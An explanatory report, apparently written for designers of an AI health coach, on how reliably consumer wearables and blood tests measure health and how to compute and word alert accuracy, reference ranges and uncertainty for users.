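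If a randomised trial shows that people who act on a device's readings become healthier, the device must be accurate enough for that purpose. Few consumer measurements have this kind of evidence, so a coach usually has to start by checking accuracy.

### How GRADE rates certainty

Many reviewers of medical evidence use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies have serious flaws, disagree with one another, involve different people or outcomes from the ones in question, or include too few participants to estimate the effect precisely, or if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished. They can raise the rating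 of observational evidence, for example when an effect is very large.

The rating describes confidence in an estimate and not the size of the benefit. High-certainty evidence can show that a treatment is useless.

*Behavioral and Psychosocial Effects of Participant-Visible Continuous Glucose Monitoring* (Makkena, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2026) used GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence from 12 studies of adults without diabetes who could see their own glucose readings. In one eight-week trial, everyone learned about foods that raise blood sugar slowly, and half also wore a sensor. The sensor group cut their carbohydrate intake by 15 grams more than the others. Makkena and colleagues rated the evidence on diet as low certainty, and the evidence on physical activity, wellbeing and the burden of wearing the device as very low. None of these outcomes is a disease, so even high-certainty evidence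 on them would not show whether the sensors prevent diabetes.

"No evidence of benefit" does not mean "evidence of no benefit." Suppose 100 people use a new sensor, 100 do not, and five in each group have a heart attack. This trial provides no evidence of benefit, but it is so small that the sensor could be preventing 70% of heart attacks or tripling them. Now suppose each group has 20,000 people and 1,000 heart attacks. This result is good evidence that the sensor has no large benefit, because the sensor is unlikely to change the risk by more than about 9% in either direction.

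Real results often fall in between. Makkena and colleagues found that wearing a glucose sensor could plausibly change physical activity by anywhere from about 43 fewer minutes of brisk walking a week to about 29 more. (The conversion to minutes assumes that brisk walking uses four times as much energy as resting.) Taken at face value, this range rules out a dramatic increase in exercise but not a modest one. They also found too little evidence to show that sensors improve wellbeing or to rule out that they harm it. A coach would overstate the evidence if it told users that "glucose sensors don't help people without diabetes" or that the sensors are proven to help.

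### Oxygen uptake and heart-rate variability

Laboratories measure VO2 max by analysing people's breath as they run to exhaustion. A watch estimates it from the heart's response to ordinary outdoor walks and runs, together with details such as age, sex and weight.

*Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10* (Lambe, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the watch's estimates with laboratory measurements in 35 healthy adults. The laboratory average was 51.5 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute, and the watch read 6.25 units too low on average. For any one person, the estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 units too low to 6 too high. The watch put five people in the correct fitness band and put 18 at least two bands away from it. *Investigating the accuracy of Apple Watch VO2 max measurements* (Lambe, O'Grady and colleagues, 2025), an earlier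 study of older models, found almost the same average error.

A coach can't correct this error by adding six units to every reading. Most participants in the 2026 study were young and very fit, and the watch underestimated fitness by only 2.4 units among the ten who were less fit. The 2025 paper cites a study in which the watch tended to overestimate fitness in unfit people, who have the most to lose from false reassurance. It also cites a pooled analysis of 14 studies of several brands, which found an average error close to zero but individual errors of up to about 10 units in either direction. Such a device may be suitable for a study of thousands of people but still mislead an individual user.

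Fitness itself has strong clinical validity. Lambe and colleagues cite an 11% lower risk of death for every additional 3.5 units. If a coach applied that figure to the watch's estimates, the average measurement error alone would make a participant's risk of death look more than a fifth too high. Neither of the Apple Watch studies tested whether seeing the estimate leads people to exercise more or live longer. Exercise is good advice for nearly everyone, and a coach can give that advice without using the estimate.

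Heart-rate variability readings seem more accurate, at least during sleep. *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability* (Dial, Hollander and colleagues, 2025) compared several consumer devices with a chest monitor in 13 healthy adults over a total of 536 nights. The average error in heart-rate variability ranged from 6% for Oura's fourth-generation ring to 16% for a Polar watch. Errors in resting heart rate were smaller, at 3% or less in the four devices the study could compare.

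Movement disturbs the optical sensors in wearables, so daytime readings may be worse. In *Effects of Missing Data on Heart Rate Variability Measured From A Smartwatch*, a Garmin watch agreed poorly with a chest monitor on most measures of variability, though only five people took part.

The meaning of the number is less certain. Dial and colleagues cite research in which heart-rate variability predicted death after cardiovascular events, but those patients were very different from a healthy runner. Variability also differs widely with age, sex and fitness, so a value of 60 means little on its own. Changes from a person's own baseline may show how they are responding to training. Dial and colleagues tested only accuracy, not whether resting on days when variability is low, as many apps suggest, makes anyone healthier.

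### Glucose sensors and biological age

A continuous glucose monitor measures glucose in the fluid just under the skin, not in the blood. Massachusetts General Hospital describes a 2020 study in which 16 healthy adults wore two brands at once, and the brands disagreed about half the time on how meals ranked. A larger study found considerable agreement between brands.

Even with one brand of glucose monitor, a single meal is a poor guide to how someone responds to a food. For *Imprecision nutrition?* (2023), Hengist, Ong and colleagues served 30 adults without diabetes the same meals about a week apart under controlled conditions. A person's glucose responses to the same meal varied about as much as their responses to different meals. An app that tells someone to give up porridge after one spike may be reacting to noise. Hengist and colleagues think personal diet advice would need many repeated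 measurements.

Glucose monitor readings taken over a week or more track health, at least in groups. *Defining Continuous Glucose Monitor Time in Range in a Large, Community-Based Cohort* reports that people with normal glucose spent 87% of their time between 70 and 140 milligrams per decilitre, compared with 77% for people with prediabetes and 46% for people with diabetes. But the people with normal glucose averaged about three hours a day above 140, so a coach that treated 140 as a limit would alarm healthy people almost every day.

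Professionals have no agreed way to read these data either. When Spartano asked clinicians whether particular sensor readings called for further testing, they rarely agreed, according to Science News. "We don't really know what is normal," she said. The case for sensors is somewhat better in people at higher risk. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring in People at High Risk of Diabetes and Dysglycaemia* (Liarakos, Panagiotou and colleagues, 2025) found no strong evidence for giving sensors to everyone at risk of diabetes, but found promising results in some groups, including people with obesity or prediabetes.

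Biological-age scores are harder to assess because the name covers many methods. The best-studied scores are *epigenetic clocks*, which estimate age from chemical marks on DNA, usually in blood. Evidence for them doesn't apply to scores based on wearable data, like the one that worried Ruth.

In *Biological Versus Technical Reliability of Epigenetic Clocks*, Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues (2026) scored the reliability of 18 clocks, with 1 meaning perfect agreement between repeated measurements. When laboratories ran the same blood sample twice, most clocks scored above 0.9. When researchers took several samples from the same person within hours or days, around events such as a meal or a stressful task, most scored only about 0.4 to 0.7. The two kinds of reliability were almost completely uncorrelated.

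A company can advertise an impressive reliability figure for an unstable score. *From the lab to lifestyle* gives a laboratory reliability of about 0.96 for DunedinPACE, the clock behind one consumer finger-prick test. Sehgal and colleagues also rate it as technically excellent, but they found it unreliable across a single day. If a customer tests before and after a month of dieting, the difference could come from a recent meal rather than the diet.

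Several epigenetic clocks predict illness and death in large populations, but laboratories still lack common reference standards. Steve Horvath, who developed some of the best-known clocks, said that different validated laboratories cannot yet produce the same reading, as Roberts reports in *Epigenetic Clocks Power Biological Age Data*. She also notes that most companies' plans for lowering a high score consist of familiar advice to eat well, sleep enough, and avoid smoking and alcohol. If everyone gets the same plan, the score can help only by motivating people to follow it.

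The cardiologist Eric Topol is more hopeful. In Scientific American's *A Longevity Expert Breaks Down the Science and Hype of Biological Aging*, he expects doctors will eventually use clocks to find organs that are ageing too fast and to check whether treatment slows that ageing. This may happen with the more reliable clocks, which Sehgal and colleagues found gave more consistent estimates of how people responded to a vegan diet.

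### LDL cholesterol as a contrast

Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol contributes to fatty deposits in the arteries. Laboratories measure or calculate it with well-standardised methods, but the usual calculation becomes unreliable when triglycerides, another blood fat, are very high.

*Cardiovascular event rate modifies response to pharmacologic LDL-C lowering in primary prevention* (Karungi, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) pooled 17 randomised trials of LDL-lowering drugs. Nearly all of the 105,879 participants had no known artery disease. The drugs reduced heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. For each 1 millimole per litre (about 39 milligrams per decilitre) reduction in LDL, the risk of these events fell by an estimated 36% in people with a 1% yearly risk and by 13% in people with a 3% yearly risk. In both groups, that is roughly four fewer events per 1,000 people per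 year. The difference in percentage reduction comes from comparing separate trials, so it is less certain than the overall benefit.

These trials tested drugs, not the cholesterol test, so the test's usefulness depends on whether its result leads to the right treatment. Guidelines connect results to treatment. The American College of Cardiology's *ACC/AHA Issue Updated Guideline for Managing Lipids, Cholesterol* (2026) sets an LDL goal below 100 milligrams per decilitre for people at borderline or intermediate risk of a first heart attack or stroke, and below 70 for people at high risk. According to EBSCO, a medical information publisher, the guideline's main points include a lipid test every five years from age 19.

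A marker can also be useful when people can do little to change it directly. The same guideline recommends measuring lipoprotein(a), the test the columnist's doctor added, at least once in adulthood. Lifestyle barely affects it, and Wiedermann and colleagues note that trials have not yet shown whether lowering it prevents heart attacks. But a high level raises long-term risk and can strengthen the case for lowering LDL.

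| Measurement | Is it accurate? | Does it track or predict health? | Does acting on it help? | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VO2 max from an Apple Watch | Poor for one person; accuracy of trends unknown | Yes for measured fitness, much less certain for the estimate | Not shown | Lambe and colleagues |
| Heart-rate variability during sleep | Fair to good, depending on the device | After cardiovascular events, yes; in healthy people, mainly as a personal trend | Not shown | Dial and colleagues |
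| Glucose sensor, no diabetes | Brands mostly agree; responses to single meals are unreliable | Yes for groups over a week or more; no agreed normal range | May improve diet (low certainty); effect on disease not shown | Hengist and colleagues; Makkena and colleagues |
| Biological age from DNA | Repeats well on one sample, poorly within a day; laboratories differ | Yes in large populations, uncertain for one person | Not shown | Sehgal and colleagues; Roberts |
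| LDL cholesterol | Good, except with very high triglycerides | Yes | Yes, when the result guides treatment | Karungi and colleagues; American College of Cardiology |

"Not shown" in this table means that evidence is missing, not that researchers have ruled out a benefit. A measurement too weak to justify alarming a user can't justify reassuring them either, so an excellent VO2 max estimate is no reason to dismiss a user's breathlessness.

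### When the device changes and the body does not

A sudden shift in a wearable's readings can come from the device, as the columnist's new watches showed. A software update can also change a person's readings overnight on a watch they already own. In 2021, for example, Apple changed the algorithm it uses to estimate VO2 max.

Brands also define the same measurement differently. According to Dial and colleagues, Garmin reports resting heart rate as the lowest half-hour average in 24 hours, while Polar averages the first four hours of sleep. Someone who switches from Polar to Garmin will probably see a lower resting heart rate, because the lowest half-hour is nearly always below that average. For heart-rate variability, Oura averages the whole night, and WHOOP gives more weight to the last period of deep sleep.

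Circumstances can skew a device's fitness estimate too. Heat, hills and a heavy bag all make the heart work harder, which may lower the estimate. A person who starts walking to work with a laptop could seem less fit even though their fitness is improving. A drug that slows the heart could make someone seem fitter than they are.

A coach can catch many of these errors if it stores the device model and software version with every reading. When a value jumps on the day the device or software changes, the coach should start a new baseline and not describe a trend that spans the change. Wearing the old and new devices together for a few nights would show how much their readings differ. But a user may fall ill around the time they switch watches, and some people buy a watch because their heart has been racing. The coach should ask about symptoms and have the user count their pulse for a minute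 before attributing a jump in heart rate to the device.

### An evidence table or the model's memory

The simplest place to store these judgements is the coach's underlying model, which was trained on a great deal of medical writing. This needs almost no maintenance, covers thousands of measurements and lets the coach respond to unusual combinations of results. But nobody can inspect what the model has learned, tell how old a particular judgement is or correct it reliably, and its assessment of the same evidence may vary from one conversation to the next.

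A model's medical knowledge can also become outdated. In March 2026 a new American cholesterol guideline replaced the 2018 one, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ACC, AHA Release New Clinical Guideline For Managing Dyslipidemia* (2026). It adopted a risk calculator called PREVENT because older calculators had overestimated the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke by 40% to 50%. A model trained mostly on earlier text may still use the old equations.

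A partial update can be just as misleading. Suppose PREVENT estimates a man's ten-year risk at 7.5%, which the new guideline classes as intermediate, with an LDL goal below 100. An older calculator that overestimates by 40% would give 10.5%. If the model has learned the new categories but still uses the old calculator, it will class him as high risk and give him a goal below 70.

The alternative is an *evidence table* that people maintain and the model must consult. Each entry would cover one measurement from one device or laboratory method. It would include answers to the three questions, a GRADE rating where reviewers have made one, the kind of people the researchers tested, known artefacts, sources, and the dates of the last and next reviews. The software around the model should fetch the entry whenever a user asks about that measurement, because the model may skip the lookup if it is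 left to decide. If there is no entry, the coach should tell the user that it can't judge the number.

Such a table would have many gaps. Lambe and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers have validated fewer than 5% of consumer wearables for everything they measure. The evidence also lags behind new devices. The Series 10 study finished collecting data in January 2025 and was published in April 2026, while Apple updates its watches every year. Lambe and colleagues call for "living" validation that keeps pace with new models. Until that exists, editors must either leave the entries for the newest devices blank or assume that these devices perform like older ones. If they make that assumption, they should state it in the entry.

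Paid experts would have to maintain the table, and their mistakes would reach every user at once. They also cannot look up some of the facts, because WHOOP does not publish exactly how it weights a night's readings and Garmin does not disclose how often its sensor samples the pulse. A strict table could also make the coach less helpful if it led the coach to dismiss a worrying pattern because the device has no entry. The model would still need its general knowledge to recognise symptoms and explain what a measurement is.

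GAO has suggested a public version of part of this work, a database of wearables that have passed independent certification. Companies would not each have to judge their own sensors, and patients and clinicians could use the database too. GAO warns that a certificate separate from the Food and Drug Administration's review could confuse people, and that the cost of testing could favour large manufacturers. Certification would also mainly establish accuracy. Someone whose certified watch measured heart-rate variability perfectly would still not know whether a reading of 60 called for any action.

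## Working out what a result means for one person

A reliable measurement can mean different things for different people. An Apple Watch warning of possible high blood pressure is right about half the time for a 25-year-old and about four times in five for a 65-year-old. Before a coach explains a result, it should work out how likely an alert is to be correct, whether an odd value on a long blood panel is more than chance, and whether a change since the last test is real. These calculations are short, but they depend on facts about the person that the coach often doesn't have.

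### How often an alert is right

The *positive predictive value* of a test is the share of people it flags who have the condition. True alerts come from people with the condition, so they make up sensitivity × base rate of everyone tested. False alerts come from everyone else and make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate). Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

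The Apple Watch's hypertension notification is a good worked example because its accuracy and the relevant base rates are public. Hypertension, or long-term high blood pressure, rarely causes symptoms but can lead to heart attacks and strokes. The watch's optical sensor records how the blood vessels respond to each heartbeat, but it does not measure blood pressure. Software scores these recordings over 30 days and alerts the wearer if the average score passes a threshold. The feature is for people aged 22 or over who are not pregnant and have never been diagnosed with hypertension.

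Apple (2025) tested the feature on 1,863 people who also measured their blood pressure at home twice a day for a month. Of these, 585 averaged at least 130 for the upper figure or 80 for the lower one, which counts as hypertension under American guidelines. The watch alerted 241 of them, a sensitivity of 41.2%. It correctly gave no alert to 1,179 of the other 1,278 people, a specificity of 92.3%.

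Researchers then combined these figures with a national health survey, as described in the University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* (2026). Among adults who could use the feature, they put the base rate of hypertension at 14% for those under 30 and 45% for those aged 60 or over. In counts of people, the calculation looks like this:

| Out of 1,000 eligible adults | Under 30 | 60 or over |
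|---|---|---|
| Have hypertension | 140 | 450 |
| Have it and get an alert | 58 | 185 |
| Don't have it but get an alert | 66 | 42 |
| **Chance of hypertension after an alert** | 58 of 124 (47%) | 185 of 227 (81%) |
| Have it but get no alert | 82 | 265 |
| **Chance of hypertension without an alert** | 82 of 876 (9%) | 265 of 773 (34%) |

The researchers got the same results, except that they got 10% for a young person without an alert, probably because they used an unrounded base rate. A coach should also leave rounding until the end. If it rounded the watch's accuracy to 41% and 92% first, the 47% would become 45%.

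*Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026) also expresses this accuracy in *likelihood ratios*, which show how much a result should change the odds. An alert multiplies the odds of hypertension by 5.35. For a young adult, odds of 14 to 86 become about 75 to 86, which is again a 47% chance. Getting no alert multiplies the odds by 0.64. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, so the wearer learns fairly little from getting no alert. One in three people over 60 who get no alert still has hypertension.

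A coach could make this worse by treating each month without an alert as independent evidence. If the months were independent, a year without alerts would cut an older person's chance of hypertension from 45% to less than 1%. But whatever causes the sensor to miss someone's hypertension in one month will probably still be present in later months. False alerts may also build up, since Apple's study covered one 30-day period and a regular wearer goes through about twelve a year.

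The table uses the same sensitivity and specificity for all ages, but Apple found lower sensitivity and higher specificity in people under 60. Suppose sensitivity is 35% in people under 60 and 51% in older people, and specificity is 94% and 86%, respectively. These figures are invented, but they roughly match the ratios Apple uses to illustrate the age difference. An alert would then be right 49% of the time for adults under 30 and 75% of the time for those over 60. This gap is smaller than the one in the table, but still large.

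Some errors are also less serious than others. Of the 99 false alerts in Apple's study, 53 went to people whose blood pressure was above normal but below the threshold for hypertension. The watch was better at detecting more severe hypertension, but it still missed 46% of those cases.

Using the wrong base rate can mislead people even when the accuracy figures are right. In Apple's study, 71% of the alerts (241 of 340) were correct. That figure is high because 31% of the participants had hypertension, and Apple had deliberately recruited some people at higher risk. A coach that quoted 71% to a 25-year-old would greatly overstate the chance that the alert was right.

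Everyone also belongs to several groups. According to the University of Utah, the base rate is 36% among non-Hispanic Black adults of all ages, and an alert raises the probability to 75%. The true figure for a 25-year-old Black man probably lies between 47% and 75%, and a coach without a base rate for young Black men should give him that range.

If only 1 person in 1,000 has a particular cancer, even a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity will produce about ten false alerts for each true one. Scott and Thompson therefore expect that cancer signals from wearables will need to be combined with symptoms or blood tests. If researchers have followed up real alerts, a coach can use the share that were confirmed instead of calculating it. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts* reports that physicians confirmed atrial fibrillation in 220 (13%) of 1,700 older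 adults with hypertension whose home heart monitor had flagged it as possible.

### One odd result on a long panel

Reference ranges are set so that a healthy person has a 5% chance of falling outside the range on any one test. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one abnormal result on n tests is 1 − 0.95^n. That chance is 64% for 20 tests, 96% for a 65-marker panel like WHOOP's, and 99.4% for 100 tests. A healthy person would average one abnormal result on 20 tests, about three on 65 and five on 100.

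In practice, many blood tests are related. *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* (Timbrell, 2024) treats the assumption of independence as the main weakness of this calculation. *Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference Interval Methods* (Mergen and Karahan, 2025) simulates results for two iron tests, ferritin and transferrin saturation, with different degrees of correlation. The first row below comes from the formula and the others from these simulations.

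| Correlation between the two tests | At least one abnormal | Both abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| 0.3 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 9.0% | 0.9% |
| 0.8 | 7.8% | 2.2% |

Correlation concentrates abnormal results in fewer people without changing their average number, so each row adds up to about 10%. For a panel of 20 related tests, the chance of at least one abnormal result is below 64%, but a healthy person who has one is more likely to have others. A coach that counted three closely related abnormal results as three separate warnings would exaggerate the danger.

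Mergen and Karahan recommend judging the combination with a measure called the *Mahalanobis distance*. For two tests with correlation r, let z₁ and z₂ be the number of standard deviations by which each result differs from the healthy average. The squared distance is:

D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − r²)

In healthy people, 5% have a D² above 5.99. Suppose the correlation between two tests is 0.8 and someone is 2.1 standard deviations above average on both. Both results are outside their reference ranges, which end at 1.96, but D² is only 4.9, so the combination is not unusual. Someone else is one standard deviation above average on one test and one below on the other. Both results are within their reference ranges, but D² is 10, and very few healthy people have a D² that high.

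This method could reduce false alarms and also catch disease that separate ranges miss. But Mergen and Karahan tested it only on simulated data, and a coach would need to know how each pair of tests correlates in healthy people like the user. *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision*, which covers electrical tests of the eye, gives a simpler rule: a borderline result is more worrying if related measurements are also abnormal and less worrying if they are all normal.

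Chance is a good explanation only for results slightly outside the reference range. If results follow a bell curve, the probability that at least one of 100 independent tests lands more than four standard deviations from the average is below 1%. A coach should never attribute a dangerously high potassium result to the number of tests in the panel.

Laboratories could use wider reference ranges. Timbrell cites a proposal to use a 99.9% limit, which would cut the chance of at least one false abnormal result in ten tests from 40% to 1%. But laboratories would then miss more disease, and such extreme limits are hard to estimate from 120 healthy people, the minimum that guidelines recommend.

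Doctors judge some tests, such as LDL cholesterol and haemoglobin A1c, mainly against *clinical decision limits* rather than reference ranges. These limits come from studies of who becomes ill. Many apparently healthy people have cholesterol high enough to raise their risk, so someone whose value is in the middle 95% may still need treatment. The 1 − 0.95^n formula does not apply to these limits.

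### When a change is ordinary fluctuation

A coach with access to a person's old results can compare a new result with them, but it needs to know how much the marker varies when the person's health has not changed. Laboratories express this variation as a *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. The analytical coefficient, CVa, describes how much results vary when a laboratory measures the same material repeatedly. The within-person coefficient, CVi, describes how much the marker itself varies around a person's usual level.

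The *reference change value* combines them to give the smallest difference between two results that probably reflects a real change:

reference change value = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVa² + CVi²)

The last term is the total variation in a single result. The √2 is there because both results vary, and the 1.96 sets the limit so that 95% of the differences between two results from a stable person fall within it.

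*Analytical Imprecision and Reference Change Values for Longitudinal Monitoring* (Ridzuan, Zamre and colleagues, 2026) calculated these values from 22 months of quality-control data at 29 Malaysian primary care laboratories and within-person figures from a European database. For alanine aminotransferase (ALT), an enzyme that leaks into the blood when liver cells are damaged, CVa was 3.79% and CVi was 12.6%, so the total variation in one result is √(3.79² + 12.6²), or about 13.2%. Multiplying by √2 and then by 1.96 gives a reference change value of 36.5%.

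Suppose a man's ALT was 30 units per litre in March and is 38 in September, and his laboratory's upper limit is 35. His app marks the result in red and shows an upward arrow. The 27% rise is within ordinary fluctuation, and his ALT would have to reach 41 before the rise itself suggested a real change. His result is still above the limit and may need explaining, but the coach has no good reason to tell him that his liver is getting worse.

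The limits differ greatly between markers:

| Marker | CVa | CVi | Reference change value | Is a 20% rise more than ordinary fluctuation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 1.8% | 4.7% | 14.0% | Probably |
| Creatinine (kidney function) | 3.5% | 4.4% | 15.6% | Probably |
| Total cholesterol | 1.8% | 5.4% | 15.8% | Probably |
| ALT | 3.8% | 12.6% | 36.5% | No |
| Triglycerides | 1.8% | 19.8% | 55.1% | No |

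If a coach used a 20% threshold for every test, it would raise many false alarms about triglycerides and miss real changes in creatinine. A change can also matter when both results are normal. *Prediction interval* describes an invented patient whose glucose rises from 4.22 to 5.11 millimoles per litre. Both values are inside the reference range, but the 21% increase is larger than the patient's earlier results would predict. A coach with ten or more past results could calculate personal limits this way.

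The formula can miss a slow trend, because three successive 12% rises in creatinine would each look like noise but add up to 40%. Comparing each new result with an older baseline as well as the previous one would help. The formula also applies the same percentage limit to rises and falls, which gives inconsistent results for variable markers. An increase in ALT from 30 to 41 exceeds the limit, but a return from 41 to 30 does not, because it is a fall of only 27%. Ridzuan and colleagues did not test separate limits for rises and falls.

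Comparing whole panels brings back the problem of multiple tests. With 65 markers measured twice, about three would exceed their limits even if the person's health had not changed. *Regression to the mean* can mislead people too. An unusually high result tends to be followed by a lower one, so someone who starts taking a supplement after a bad reading will often see an improvement that the supplement did not cause.

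### Whose reference range?

In January 2026 Google removed its AI summaries from searches for the normal range for liver blood tests or liver function tests. According to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026), the Guardian had reported that the summaries gave many numbers with little context and did not account for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. The British Liver Trust (2026), a charity that had raised the problem with Google, feared that people with serious liver disease would believe their results were normal and skip a follow-up appointment. It welcomed the change but warned that a differently worded question could still produce a misleading summary.

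Google replied that its clinicians had found much of the information accurate and supported by high-quality websites. Both sides could be right, because a range that is correct for one laboratory's patients can be wrong for the person reading it.

Laboratories that use different methods can get different results from the same blood. Timbrell cites a comparison in which two manufacturers' ferritin tests differed by 31% to 57% at the levels where doctors make decisions. Someone who had one test at a hospital and the next through an app could appear to have a large change in their iron stores when there was none. A coach should use the range printed on the user's own report and should not calculate a change between results from two laboratories unless their methods are known to agree.

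Sex hormones affect creatinine, haemoglobin and cholesterol, and many other markers vary with age. When transgender people take hormones, many of their results move close to the range for their affirmed gender, but this depends on how long they have been treated. Timbrell suggests showing both the male and female ranges when it is unclear which applies.

Pregnancy increases the fluid in the blood, which dilutes haemoglobin and albumin, a protein made by the liver. A haemoglobin result that would suggest anaemia in another woman may therefore be normal in a pregnant one. Some laboratories have separate thyroid hormone ranges for each trimester, but many other tests affected by pregnancy have no trimester-specific ranges.

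Medicines usually change the result, not the reference range. Some diuretics, for example, lower potassium, and the low level can be dangerous even though the cause is known. The coach should mention the medicine as a possible explanation without treating the result as harmless. *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios* (2025) also lists obesity, smoking, physical activity and inflammation among the factors that affect common blood tests. Even clenching a fist while giving blood can raise measured potassium.

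Adjusting a result for personal characteristics does not always help. Black people tend to have higher vitamin B12 levels than the mostly white groups used to set the usual ranges, so relying on those ranges has probably hidden some deficiencies in Black people. But a race adjustment in the standard estimate of kidney function made some Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, and guidelines dropped it in 2021.

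An existing disease can make a normal result suspicious. Liver failure lowers urea in the blood and kidney disease raises it, so a normal urea level in someone with liver failure may mean that their kidneys are failing too. A coach that checked only whether the level was in the normal range would reassure this person.

### What to ask before calculating

People often don't know which of these facts matter. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) found that a clearly worded health question can still lack the personal fact that determines the answer. Having the models rephrase the question helped little, because only the user had the missing information. With that information, the models' answers generally struck a better balance between spotting unsafe foods and avoiding needless dietary restrictions.

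Users seem willing to answer such questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared an AI that asked for context with the standard model it was built from, and they preferred the one that asked. Their preference does not show that its advice was more accurate. Medical records can supply some missing facts, but a coach should confirm anything that may have changed, such as a pregnancy or a new prescription.

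| Question | Facts the coach needs | What to say without them |
|---|---|---|
| Is this alert right? | Age, existing diagnoses, pregnancy, symptoms, recent measurements with a proper device | "I can't give you one figure without your age. These alerts are right for about half of people under 30 and four in five people over 60." |
| Is this blood result unusual? | The laboratory's range, age, sex, pregnancy, medicines, related results | "I need the range printed on your report. Ranges differ between laboratories, so I don't want to guess." |
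| Has this marker really changed? | Both values and dates, both laboratories, recent illness or hard exercise, the marker's usual variation | "I don't know how much this marker normally varies, so I can't tell whether the rise is real." |

The coach should ask about symptoms first, because the base rates above describe people who have not sought a diagnosis. A young man who gets an alert and also has a severe headache and blurred vision needs medical help, and a calculation based on healthy people his age could wrongly reassure him. Before asking about anything else, the coach can run the calculation with each plausible answer and ask only if the answer would change its advice.

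Ordinary software should do the arithmetic, using figures from the evidence table. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven language models a series of coin flips and tracked their estimates of the next result. The models usually adjusted in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller ones often moved too little, and larger ones often became too confident. In a separate triage task, the models judged urgency less well when conversing with a simulated patient than when only reading the same evidence. These were older open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Current models can easily do the sums in this section, but ordinary software is still preferable because it gives the same answer every time.

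## Wording weak evidence so that people understand it

If a coach tells a user that "there is some uncertainty about this result," the user has to guess what is uncertain and by how much, because the sentence is true of almost every result. Researchers have compared vague sentences like this with more specific ones, and the specific ones usually do better.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Suppose someone without diabetes sees a spike on a glucose sensor after breakfast. The reading may be a fluke. If it is accurate, nobody can tell whether this person will ever develop diabetes, and research may not show that acting on such readings helps. A coach that calls all of this "uncertain" hides the fact that each doubt has a different remedy.

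| What is uncertain | What the coach could write | What would reduce the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the measurement is right | "The same breakfast can give you quite different readings on different days." | Measuring again |
| What will happen to this person | "Some people with readings like yours develop diabetes and others don't. I can't tell which you will be." | More facts about the person, though chance always remains |
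| How good the research is | "Researchers don't know whether wearing a sensor prevents diabetes." | Better studies |

A user who hears only "uncertain" may keep repeating a test when the uncertainty comes from gaps in the research. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, call doubt about a number *direct uncertainty* and doubt about the evidence behind it *indirect uncertainty*. They tested only direct uncertainty, so their results apply more to a coach's figures than to what it says about the quality of research.

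### Counts of people and simple tables

*Natural frequencies* are risks given as counts of people, such as 7 in 1,000. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes an experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, who gave 24 experienced physicians the base rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate of a screening test for bowel cancer. They asked the physicians how likely a patient with a positive result was to have the cancer. Their answers ranged from 1% to 99%, and the correct answer was about 5%. When another 24 physicians were given the same facts in natural frequencies, 16 got it right.

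Most people fail at this kind of problem even when it is stated in natural frequencies. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies in which people solved about 24% of problems with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. Training helps a great deal, but few people will take a course before using a health app. According to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out what a positive mammogram meant before they learned to translate probabilities into natural frequencies, and 87% could afterwards.

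A coach can avoid the problem by calculating the chance that an alert is right and stating it, then giving the counts that show why the alert is so often wrong. For a 25-year-old whose watch gives a hypertension alert, it could write: "At your age, this alert is right about half the time. Out of every 1,000 people under 30, about 124 would get it. Of those, 58 have high blood pressure and 66 don't."

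When a choice has several benefits and harms, people understand them better from a table than from a paragraph. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* notes that a German guideline found only two small trials of *fact boxes*, short tables that compare what happens with and without a treatment. A much larger trial has since filled part of this gap. In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) gave 2,305 UK adults information about either antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccines for older people. Those who saw a fact box answered 79.6% of the questions about it correctly, compared with 69.7% for those who read the same facts as prose. The benefit seemed to hold at every level of education and numeracy. Trust and treatment choices hardly differed between the two formats.

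Six weeks later, people remembered little from either format (29.8% and 27.7% correct). When they saw the material again, the gap between the formats returned. A coach should therefore show the table again when the decision comes up.

In the trial, about 8% of the people who left comments thought "out of 100" meant that 100 people had been studied, and many complained that the study was too small. It may be clearer for a coach to say "out of every 100 people who take this" and give the size of the studies separately. Other people complained that the information had no source, because the survey company had left it out by mistake. Brick and colleagues also advise against the "1 in 40" style, which readers understand poorly.

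### Whether candour costs trust

Companies may worry that users will stop trusting a coach that admits what it doesn't know. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar worry about official statistics in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read short texts containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw the figure alone, some saw it with a range, and others saw it with a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

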